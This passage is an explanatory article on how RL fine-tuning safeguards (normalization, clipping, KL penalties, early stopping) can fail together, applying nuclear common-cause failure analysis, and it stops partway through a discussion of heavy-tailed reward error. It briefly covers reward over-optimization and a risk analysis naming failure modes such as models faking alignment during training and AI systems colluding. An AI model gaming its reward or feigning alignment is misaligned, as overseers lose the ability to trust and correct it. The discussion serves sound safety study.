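# Do the Stabilizing Safeguards in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Fail Independently or Together?

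## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning works and what the four safeguards do

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already write fluent text. The model generates answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates each answer, and the model's weights are updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its output as the score. For mathematics and code, they can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the generated code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's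 R1 with the first successful use of this automatic checking.

RL fine-tuning is more prone to sudden spikes and crashes than ordinary language-model training, so developers combine several safeguards. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven stabilizing measures in a single open-source training framework. Four kinds of safeguard matter most here. Normalization puts rewards or advantages on a fixed scale. Clipping limits the incentive to change the model much based on one batch of answers. A KL penalty discourages movement away from the model's starting point, and early stopping ends an update or a whole run when some measured quantity goes wrong. These safeguards back each other up only if one still works when another has failed, which depends on what each one measures and when in training it acts.

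### One training step

RL researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" because it is a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In each training step, the policy generates one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, drawing every token at random according to its probabilities. A scorer then gives each finished answer a reward.

A raw reward is hard to use alone, since 0.7 may be a good result on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. The training program therefore converts it into an advantage, A, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Each token contributes A × ∇log p to the update direction, where p is the probability the policy gives that token and ∇ is the slope with respect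 to the model's weights.

Generating answers is slow. Hu and colleagues measured it at about 80% of total training time for a model with 7 billion parameters. Developers therefore like to take several gradient steps from one batch, but after the first of these the answers come from a policy that no longer exists. To correct for that, the program weights each token by the probability ratio

ρ = p / p_old

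where p_old is the token's probability under the policy that generated the batch. A token that has since become 10% more likely gets a weight of 1.1. After the last gradient step the program discards the batch, the updated policy becomes the "old" one, and the next step begins with fresh answers and with ρ back at 1.

Most work on language models runs this loop with one of two algorithms. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI designed PPO (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) for simulated robots and Atari games, so that they could safely take several gradient steps on each batch of data. PPO gets its "expected" reward from a value network, another model that predicts the reward a half-finished answer will earn. This is hard to predict when only the last token carries a reward. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested value networks on mathematical reasoning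 and found that they barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network to save memory. The policy samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original run, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

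### Normalization

GRPO computes the advantage of answer i from its reward r_i and the rewards of its group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, eight answers to one question might each be scored 1 if correct and 0 if not. If one answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on group size, the diversity of the rewards and the convention for the standard deviation. The standard deviation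 here is calculated by dividing the sum of squares by eight. Dividing by seven, the other common convention, changes +2.65 and −0.38 to +2.47 and −0.35.

Normalization keeps the advantages on a constant scale, so one learning rate works whether the scorer's values range from 0 to 1 or from −50 to 50. Subtracting the mean also removes much of the noise from the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers receive the same reward. It multiplies the deviations by about three in the group with one correct answer, but by two in the group with four. Lambert describes this as a trade-off, since a rare success on a hard question may be the example worth learning from. But if the grader marked that one answer correct by mistake, the answer still receives the same advantage of +2.65. Normalization can also enlarge trivial differences.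 If a reward model scores four answers at 0.700 and four at 0.702, the advantages again come out near +1 and −1, as though half the answers had been wrong.

PPO usually applies the same normalization over the whole batch. Kazemnejad and colleagues normalize all advantages to zero mean and unit variance across every machine in the run. They do not normalize the rewards, because these already lie between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues normalize both advantages and rewards.

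### Clipping

PPO and GRPO share a clipped objective. For each token, the program maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip(…) replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range, and ε is typically 0.2. What this does depends on the sign of the advantage.

When the advantage is positive, the expression equals A × min(ρ, 1 + ε). Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated the batch. The objective rises until the token's probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. When the advantage is negative, the expression equals A × max(ρ, 1 − ε), and the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 0.08.

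In every other case the ordinary update applies, even when the ratio is far out of range. If a token with a negative advantage has become five times as likely, it keeps its full gradient, because that gradient pushes the ratio back toward the range. The gradient grows with the ratio, though, and some implementations add another limit for this case. veRL, a widely used framework, sets this limit at a ratio of 3 by default.

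Clipping removes a token's own contribution to pushing its ratio beyond 1.2, but all tokens share the same weights, so updates driven by other tokens can still push the ratio past that limit.

Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping because repeated gradient steps on the same batch often led to "destructively large policy updates". They compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The negative average was mostly due to one task, on which training made the policy far worse than it was at the start. The networks had two layers of 64 units and were trained from scratch, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a language model that is already competent when fine-tuning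 begins.

Clipping has no effect when each batch is used for only one gradient step, which is a common setting. The policy has not yet changed at that step, so p = p_old and ρ = 1 for every token. Both terms inside the minimum then equal A, and the gradient is A × ∇log p, the same as without clipping. This holds only if both probabilities come from the program that computes the updates. If p_old comes from the separate program that generated the answers, ρ can differ from 1 even at the first step.

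Clipping therefore has an effect only when training takes more than one gradient step per batch, and the number of steps varies widely. The original GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so clipping was in its formula but had no effect. The example settings of Hu and colleagues go through each batch of 1,024 once in mini-batches of 128, which makes eight steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues take sixteen. Lambert reports sixteen for DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO for long reasoning, and four for the smaller Tülu 3 models, whose developers reduced the number to one for the 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable.

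Even where clipping acts, it limits how much token probabilities change only within one batch. A token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of twenty batches ends up about 38 times as likely, without ever leaving the permitted range.

### The KL penalty

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p / p_ref), where p is the policy's probability for each possible next token and p_ref is a second model's probability for the same token. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical.

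RL researchers use this quantity for two different purposes. Schulman and colleagues tried a penalty on the distance between the current policy and the *previous* one as an alternative to clipping. Their program doubled the penalty's coefficient when an update overshot a target distance by half, and halved it when the update fell equally short. That distance starts again from zero with every batch. In language-model training, "KL penalty" normally refers to the distance from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model as it was before RL fine-tuning. This distance accumulates over the whole run, and so the penalty can resist slow drift of the kind clipping permits. (An iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round, which lets the anchor itself move.)

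The penalty can enter in two places. RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, token by token:

reward for the token − β × log(p / p_ref)

with β setting its strength. GRPO leaves the reward alone and subtracts β times the estimated divergence from the objective directly, which *DeepSeekMath* justifies as keeping the calculation of the advantage simple. The choice also determines how the safeguards interact. A penalty inside the reward becomes part of the advantage, so normalization rescales it and clipping can switch it off along with everything else the token contributes. A penalty in the objective stands outside both and still acts when a group's advantages are all zero.

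Summing over every possible answer is out of the question, so programs estimate the divergence from the tokens the policy happened to draw. The researcher John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, described the estimators now in use, which go by the names k1 and k3:

k1 = log(p / p_ref)

k3 = p_ref / p − log(p_ref / p) − 1

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144. Drawing the first token yields k1 = 0.693 and k3 = 0.193; drawing the second yields k1 = −0.405 and k3 = 0.095. Both estimators average 0.144, but k1 varies much more and can be negative, which a divergence cannot be. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* identifies the same two defects in the simple sampling estimator, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*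 (2026) says k3 helps stabilize training because it has lower variance and is never negative.

According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, k3 is guaranteed to be right on average only if the tokens came from the distribution that the program is scoring. This condition fails from the second gradient step on a batch, because the older policy drew the tokens.

The estimates also differ when they are placed in the objective, because training then follows their slope rather than their value. The slope of k1 is ∇log p, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so k1 in the objective exerts no systematic pull toward the reference. (Inside the reward it works as intended, because there it multiplies ∇log p like any other reward.) The slope of k3 is (1 − p_ref / p) × ∇log p. On average this is the slope of the divergence taken in the opposite direction,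 from reference to policy, and the factor multiplying ∇log p never exceeds 1 for a token that the policy has come to favour. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty's pull on such a token is at most 0.04, against a push of 2.65 for the lone correct answer in the group of eight. This comparison somewhat overstates the push, since positive and negative advantages partly cancel over a batch. Even so, a KL term of this form only weakly restrains any single token, however far that token has moved.

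### Early stopping

Early stopping refers to two practices that differ in timescale. Some PPO implementations measure the KL divergence between the current and previous policies after each gradient step and skip the batch's remaining steps once it passes a limit. This is similar to clipping, but it relies on the batch average and stops all further updates on that batch, whereas clipping removes the gradient from individual tokens. With only one gradient step per batch, there are no remaining steps to skip, so neither this kind of stopping nor clipping has any effect.

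Ending a whole run is a slower decision, and its value depends on what the developer watches. A falling training reward shows that the policy is getting worse at its task. A sharp rise in KL divergence from the reference can point to a bug or a broken model, which is why, as Lambert notes, researchers follow it closely even between runs. Of these measures, only a held-out score, based on questions or a judge never used in training, can show that the reward is rising for the wrong reasons. Kazemnejad and colleagues apply this form of stopping after the fact, letting each run finish and then keeping the checkpoint that did best on a validation set of 500 competition problems or 373 grade-school ones. Lambert adds a cruder check for broken set-ups. Scores on general-knowledge tests such as MMLU hardly change under fine-tuning, so a drop of 10 to 20 points means that something is badly wrong.

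### Collapse and over-optimization

The safeguards address two harms that are easily confused. The first is collapse, a lasting fall in the policy's performance during training. One example is the robot policy that ended up worse than random. In a language model, collapse may appear as repeated text or strings of special characters. It usually lowers the training reward too, so anyone watching the reward curve can see it.

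Over-optimization is hard to see in the main training curve because the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off and then declines. This happens when the policy finds answers that score well but help the user less. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens that a reward model happens to overrate. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed this effect by splitting a set of human preferences in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the other. Over-optimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. An over-optimized policy gets better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts,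 but the reward model is an imperfect measure of quality.

Normalization and clipping are meant to prevent collapse by keeping each update to a reasonable size, but neither checks whether the reward is reliable. *DeepSeekMath* and Hu and colleagues both describe the KL penalty as a way to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model. The penalty may also slow a collapse, since it keeps the policy near a competent reference. Stopping an update at a KL limit serves the same purpose as clipping, while stopping a whole run can guard against either collapse or over-optimization, depending on which score is monitored. A developer who uses all four safeguards therefore has fewer than four against either problem. Only the KL penalty and stopping a run based on a held-out score protect against over-optimization.

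### Which safeguards developers use today

Lambert describes a KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, but many developers have removed it when training on automatically checked answers. Lambert names Magistral, Open Reasoner Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the projects that did so, and gives two reasons: the runs grew longer and needed room for exploration, and a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, leaves the penalty out "for simplicity and memory saving", since using it requires keeping the reference model loaded. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems, also omits it. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a language model to play Go, still uses GRPO with the penalty.

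| Recipe | Normalization | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | by group of 64 | in the formula, idle with one update per batch | β = 0.04, in the objective |
| Hu and colleagues | rewards and advantages | ε = 0.2 | β = 0.01 |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues (PPO) | advantages, by batch | ε = 0.2 | β = 0.0001, in the objective |
| *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* | by group | yes | omitted |
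| *Mixing Expert Knowledge* | by group | yes | yes, in the objective |
| *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* | by group | yes | omitted |

A "yes" in the last column can include cases where β is very small. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried four values of β for PPO, from 0.1 to 0.0001, and chose the smallest.

Nearly all algorithms still use clipping, though often in a looser form. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Magistral, INTELLECT-2 and RAGEN also use asymmetric limits. Other algorithms change what they clip. GSPO clips a single ratio computed for the whole answer, and CISPO caps the weight on each token without setting its gradient to zero. Both came from organizations training very large models in which the token-level ratio had become erratic.

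Every recipe in the table normalizes in some way, but the details differ. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to lopsided groups. Magistral and MiMo normalize over the batch instead of the group. DAPO discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, since their advantages are zero.

Early stopping rarely appears in a published formula because people mostly decide when to stop by looking at training curves, but it can still matter a lot. For Olmo 3, a fully open family of models from late 2025, the team passed over checkpoints that scored higher on chat benchmarks judged by a language model and released one that did better in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

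## What common-cause failure analysis asks of a set of safeguards

Developers who combine several safeguards face a problem that nuclear engineers know from backup pumps and generators. A plant that needs only one of its three pumps can lose any two, but a single maintenance error can stop all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the US regulator's database of such events goes back to 1980. Analysts ask which single condition could defeat several backups and how it would reach them.

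### Causes and coupling factors

The manual for that database, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), sets four conditions for a common-cause event. Two or more components must fail, or be in such poor condition that they would have failed if needed. The failures must happen close enough together to make it doubtful that the system could do its task. They must have a single cause and a single mechanism that spread it to all the components. They must also occur inside the boundary analysts have drawn around each component, so a pump that fails only because it has no electricity does not count.

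The root cause is the basic reason for a failure, and correcting it can prevent a recurrence. Operators often see the proximate cause first, which is the condition that most readily explains the failure. In the manual's example, a pump stops because of high humidity, but the underlying causes are a steam leak and a control cabinet that maintenance staff had not sealed. A fine-tuning team might similarly report a spike in KL divergence when the underlying problem was a change in numerical precision that someone made a week earlier.

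A root cause can break several components only if they share a coupling factor, a property that exposes them all to the same cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts coupling factors into five classes: hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. At one plant, two pumps lost suction because both drew from the top of a supply pipe where air had collected. A third pump drew from the side of the same pipe and kept working. At another plant, three of four pumps wore out because they all took in abrasive particles from the ocean.

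Better parts, training and testing defend against the causes of failure. They make each component fail less often, but do not necessarily reduce the proportion of failures that hit several components at once. Barriers, different types of equipment and staggered maintenance defend against coupling, so single failures may continue but are less likely to coincide. In fine-tuning, fixing a bug in the reward function defends against a cause, while checking the policy with a judge that shares no data or code with the reward function defends against coupling.

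Analysts apply these ideas to a common-cause component group, a set of components that could plausibly fail together from a single cause. Here the group is the four safeguards. A safeguard counts as failed when it no longer does its job, even if its code runs as written.

### How a small shared fraction changes the odds

The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes as useful when data on common causes are scarce. It divides the failures of each component into those that strike it alone and those that strike the whole group. Engineers write the shared fraction as β, but b avoids confusion with the coefficient of the KL penalty. If each of n components fails with probability Q, then approximately

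P(all fail) = bQ + [(1 − b)Q]ⁿ

Suppose three safeguards each fail in a tenth of runs. If their failures are independent, b is zero and all three fail together with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause shared by all three, b is 0.1 and the probability is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011, which is about eleven times as high.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth one reduces the probability that all of them fail only from 0.0107 to 0.0101, because safeguards of that kind cannot bring it below bQ = 0.01. Adding instead a safeguard that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 0.0054. A poor safeguard with separate weaknesses is therefore a better addition than a good one that shares the group's weaknesses.

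The tenth in this example is invented. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives an average shared fraction of about 2% for pairs of components in US nuclear plants, but 22% for failures due to extreme environmental stress, such as debris in a water intake. Because the shared fraction depends heavily on the cause, a single value for all the faults that can affect a training run would be misleading. The model also assumes that a common cause makes every member of the group fail, which is too pessimistic if the cause does not affect some safeguards.

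### Independent given the cause, dependent overall

Two safeguards can fail together often even if neither affects the other. In another invented example, 10% of training runs have some fault. Each of two safeguards fails in 90% of runs with the fault and 5% of runs without it. Within each kind of run, the two fail independently.

| Runs | Share of all runs | Each safeguard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
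| Fault present | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| Fault absent | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All runs | 100% | 13.5% | 8.3% |

Both safeguards fail in 8.3% of runs, whereas multiplying the overall failure rate of 13.5% by itself would give only 1.8%. Once one safeguard has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 62%, because the first failure suggests that the fault is present. Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysts reason similarly when they assess incidents. If a deficiency could have affected all the redundant components, they raise their estimate of the probability of a common-cause failure.

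The gap between 8.3% and 1.8% has a simple formula. If f is the fraction of runs with the fault, and d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which the fault raises each safeguard's failure probability, the gap is

f(1 − f) × d₁ × d₂ = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.065

The gap is zero if the fault does not affect at least one of the safeguards. It is negative if the fault weakens one safeguard and strengthens the other, because they then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

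An experimenter who runs every trial on a clean set-up sees only the second row of the table, where failures are rare and independent. If every trial contains the fault, failures are common but still independent. An experiment can therefore show the dependence only by comparing runs with and without the fault.

### A test of independence on 27 programs

Engineers once hoped that building components separately would make their failures independent. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data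 whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. At these rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed 71 times, and two of the California programs also failed on all of those inputs.

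Some of the overlap came from identical mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also describes coincident failures that came from seemingly unrelated mistakes, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. The link between them was the computation that the particular input required. This matters for safeguards that work in different ways, because one difficult condition can defeat two of them for different reasons.

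Redundancy still helped. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and a group of three with majority voting failed on about 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1 in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, rather than the factor of more than 600 expected under independence.

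Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students blamed the result on poor development practices. Knight and Leveson replied that these critics had not tested independence in their own experiments, and that a NASA-led group had found the same result with 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested, and the programs in their experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Even so, the students who wrote those programs shared only a specification. Safeguards in one training program usually also share data and code, so there is less reason to presume that they fail independently.

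### Four relations that "not independent" can mean

The simplest relation is a shared cause, where one condition makes both safeguards fail and neither failure contributes to the other. For example, clipping and a mid-batch KL limit both have no effect when training takes only one gradient step per batch. Repairing either safeguard would not help unless that setting changed.

One safeguard can also disable another. Suppose the KL penalty is inside the reward, and eight answers score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.5, so a penalty of 0.1 on one answer lowers its advantage by roughly 0.2. Now suppose a faulty scorer gives the last answer 100 instead of 1. The standard deviation rises to about 33, and the same penalty lowers the advantage by only 0.003. The faulty answer has an advantage of about 2.65, so normalization has almost cancelled the penalty on the answer where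 it mattered most. A developer can prevent this by moving the penalty out of the reward and into the objective. When one component depends on another to work, nuclear analysts write that dependency directly into their model of the plant and keep it separate from common-cause failures.

Safeguards can also overlap by doing the same job, as clipping and a mid-batch KL limit do. If the KL limit never trips while clipping works, an ablation that removes only the limit would show no effect, but the limit may still be needed when clipping fails. This overlap allows one safeguard to back up the other, and their failures can still be fully independent. An experimenter can detect the overlap by removing each safeguard alone and then both together.

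Finally, one safeguard can hide the failure of another. Suppose the KL penalty stops restraining the policy at step 600 and the run collapses at step 900. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score still gets a good model from step 500, and may reuse the recipe for a longer run without knowing that the penalty failed. N-version programming deliberately masks faults in this way to keep the system running, but masking becomes dangerous when nobody checks the components separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission records a case in which dirt had disabled the relays in several circuit breakers. Nobody found out until the breakers had to operate, because the routine tests could not reveal the problem. No other component was hiding the fault, but the plant still had less protection than its operators believed. In fine-tuning, recording how often each safeguard acts, such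 as the fraction of tokens clipped, makes hidden failures easier to find.

### What each safeguard takes as input

A training program's code shows which data each safeguard uses, so many coupling factors are visible before any experiment. Most programs store probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities. The table separates the log-probabilities that the trainer (the program that computes updates) assigns under the current or previous policy from the log-probabilities of the frozen reference model.

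| Safeguard | Reward scores | Trainer log-probabilities | Reference log-probabilities | Group or batch statistics | Held-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | yes | if the penalty is in the reward | if the penalty is in the reward | yes | no |
| Clipping | for the sign of the advantage | yes | if the penalty is in the reward | for the sign of the advantage | no |
| KL penalty in the objective | no | yes | yes | no | no |
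| KL penalty in the reward | through normalization | yes | yes | through normalization | no |
| Stopping an update at a KL limit | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stopping a run on training reward | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Stopping a run on KL from the reference | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stopping a run on a held-out score | no | no | no | no | yes |

Errors in the trainer's log-probabilities should affect the most safeguards: clipping, both forms of the KL penalty, and both kinds of KL-based stopping. One source of these errors is training-inference mismatch, where the trainer and the sampler (the program that generates answers) assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. Suppose the trainer gives a token 0.10 and the sampler gives it 0.08. If the program takes p_old from the sampler, the probability ratio starts at 1.25. With a limit of 1.2 and a positive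 advantage, clipping removes the token's gradient before the policy has changed. If the program recomputes p_old with the trainer, the ratio is exactly 1 and does not reflect the mismatch. In both cases, the tokens came from a different distribution than the trainer's, which also biases the usual estimates of KL divergence.

Wrong reward scores should affect a different set of safeguards. Normalization rescales wrong scores along with correct ones, clipping depends on the sign of an advantage computed from those scores, and a developer watching the training reward still sees it rise. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty still measures distance from the reference model correctly, but it resists movement toward good and bad answers alike. A held-out score avoids the problem unless the developer computes it with the same reward model or another trained on the same flawed preference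 data.

A wrong reference model would affect both the KL penalty and the KL monitor. Suppose a program mistakenly replaces the frozen reference with a recent copy of the policy. The policy will differ little from that copy, so the penalty will have almost no effect and the monitor will show a small distance, even if the policy has moved far from the original reference. This pairing is especially bad because most developers would use the monitor to notice that the penalty had stopped working.

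Batch statistics link the safeguards more weakly. Besides letting an outlier shrink the penalty, they can hide a problem in a few tokens. If one token in a batch of 10,000 becomes 148 times as likely, its log-ratio of 5 adds only 0.0005 to the average. A KL limit on the batch average would miss this change, but clipping could still catch it, so the two safeguards have different weaknesses here even though they use the same log-probabilities.

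Two safeguards can also be coupled through something other than these inputs. Both may depend on the same token mask, the list that marks which positions are part of the answer and which are padding. Both may come from one software library, or use settings that a team copied from a recipe for a smaller model. In the regulator's terms, these are couplings of design, quality and operation.

Safeguards that share an input can fail together, but whether they do depends on the size of the error. If the trainer's probability for a token is off by 1%, the error usually won't change whether the token's probability ratio falls within a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The same error, always in one direction, could still distort a KL estimate summed over thousands of tokens. The table therefore gives predictions that need testing. The most specific is that wrong log-probabilities should disturb both clipping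 and the KL penalty without affecting a held-out score.

### The same analysis applied to alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does a similar analysis of whole methods for making AI systems safe. It checks seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, including a sudden jump in capabilities, a model that pretends to be aligned during training, and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform.

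Dung and Mai found that three techniques have nearly the same weaknesses: RLHF, its variant with feedback from an AI system, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The last two can fail under six of the seven conditions. RLHF can fail under five, since collusion between AI systems is not a concern when people provide the feedback. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training pipeline that all three share, which is what engineers call a coupling factor. They found that debate, where two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations, complement each other better. Together they cover all but one of the conditions, although nobody has yet shown that they work well in combination.

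They imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they coincide perfectly. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. If only a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, all ten techniques fail together with probability 0.01, which is no better than a single technique with that failure rate.

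Dung and Mai reached their ratings by argument rather than experiment and describe the analysis as exploratory. In their table they rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They also treat RLHF as a single layer of protection, whereas the stabilizing safeguards are parts of that layer. Claims about these parts are easier to check because a developer can inspect their inputs and switch them on and off.

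### Where the analogy strains

Components in a common-cause group are usually nearly identical. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises analysts not to group components that differ enough to need separate failure data, such as a plant's emergency diesel generators and an additional diesel generator of a different type. Under that rule, the four training safeguards would not form a group. But the agency acknowledges in the same handbook that the rule can underestimate risk, because different types of generator may still share surroundings and maintenance practices. Unrelated programming mistakes have also caused coincident failures. Differences between safeguards are therefore a reason to expect independence only for faults that do not enter through a common input.

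Backup pumps also all do the same job, whereas some training safeguards prevent harm and others detect it. Normalization, clipping and the KL penalty act on every update, while stopping a run comes after something has gone wrong. Multiplying their failure probabilities ignores that order. Stopping a thousand steps late may be harmless if the team has saved an earlier checkpoint, but damaging if it has not. How well the preventive safeguards work can also affect how hard a failure is to detect. A sudden collapse is obvious in the reward curve, but a penalty that only partly works may slow the decline enough to make it hard to notice.

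The largest difference is that fine-tuning has no database of failure rates, so nobody can estimate b for its safeguards. Even the nuclear estimates are becoming harder to update, because common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. Wishart and colleagues point out that the nuclear database also allows only one cause per event, although several often contribute, and the same cause can spread through several coupling factors. Reports of failed training runs are likely to leave out contributing causes too, since a team that finds one plausible cause has little reason to keep looking.

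Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Training runs fail more often than that, but they are expensive, and a developer would need hundreds of them to distinguish a joint failure rate of 0.011 from one of 0.001 by counting failures. In 300 runs, about three joint failures would occur at the higher rate and probably none at the lower. Introducing a suspected fault on purpose would require far fewer runs. In the example with two safeguards, both fail in 81% of the runs that contain the fault, so ten such runs would be enough to show that the fault can defeat both.

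## What mathematics says about reward error, the KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty and a KL limit on the whole run restrict the policy's distance from the reference model, whether or not the reward is right. Developers use them against over-optimization because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, so a policy that stays near the reference should produce fewer answers that get a badly wrong score. Whether staying close keeps the harm small depends largely on how big the reward model's rare errors are.

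*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward U as true quality V plus an error X, and examines what happens to V when training raises U under a KL constraint.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Suppose the reference model answers prompts many times and the error varies from answer to answer. Let F̄(x) be the probability that the error exceeds x. The error is heavy-tailed if

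e^(tx) × F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Reward error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given error size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, and power laws have heavy ones.

A model with a length limit can produce only finitely many answers, so the reward errors on those answers have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range.

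### What a rare answer costs

Take an answer that the reference model gives with probability e^−100. This is less exotic than it looks, since any 100-token answer has that probability if its tokens have a typical probability of 0.37 each. Now suppose a new policy gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is

0.01 × log(0.01 / e^−100) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.954 − 0.010 = 0.944 nats

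where a nat is the unit of KL divergence for natural logarithms. The answer's score does not appear in this calculation. If the reward model overrates the answer by 100, the average measured reward rises by 1. If it overrates it by 10,000, the average rises by 100 at the same cost. True quality barely changes, because 99% of the answers are the same as before.

In a run that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, this change increases the objective once the answer scores more than about 94β above average, which is 3.8 when β = 0.04. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If all other answers score the same, the answer gets a probability of about 0.005% when it scores 3.6 higher than they do, but more than 99.99% when it scores 4.4 higher. The penalty therefore suppresses a rare, overrated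 answer almost completely up to some score and has little effect on it beyond that.

The tail determines whether such high scores exist among answers this rare.

| Probability that the score exceeds s | Score exceeded with probability e^−100 | Rise in average reward from moving 1% there |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal (light) | 13.9 | 0.14 |
| e^−s (light) | 100 | 1 |
| e^−√s (heavy) | 10,000 | 100 |
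| s^−3 (heavy) | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹² |

The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues generalizes this to any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any KL budget ε, however small, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

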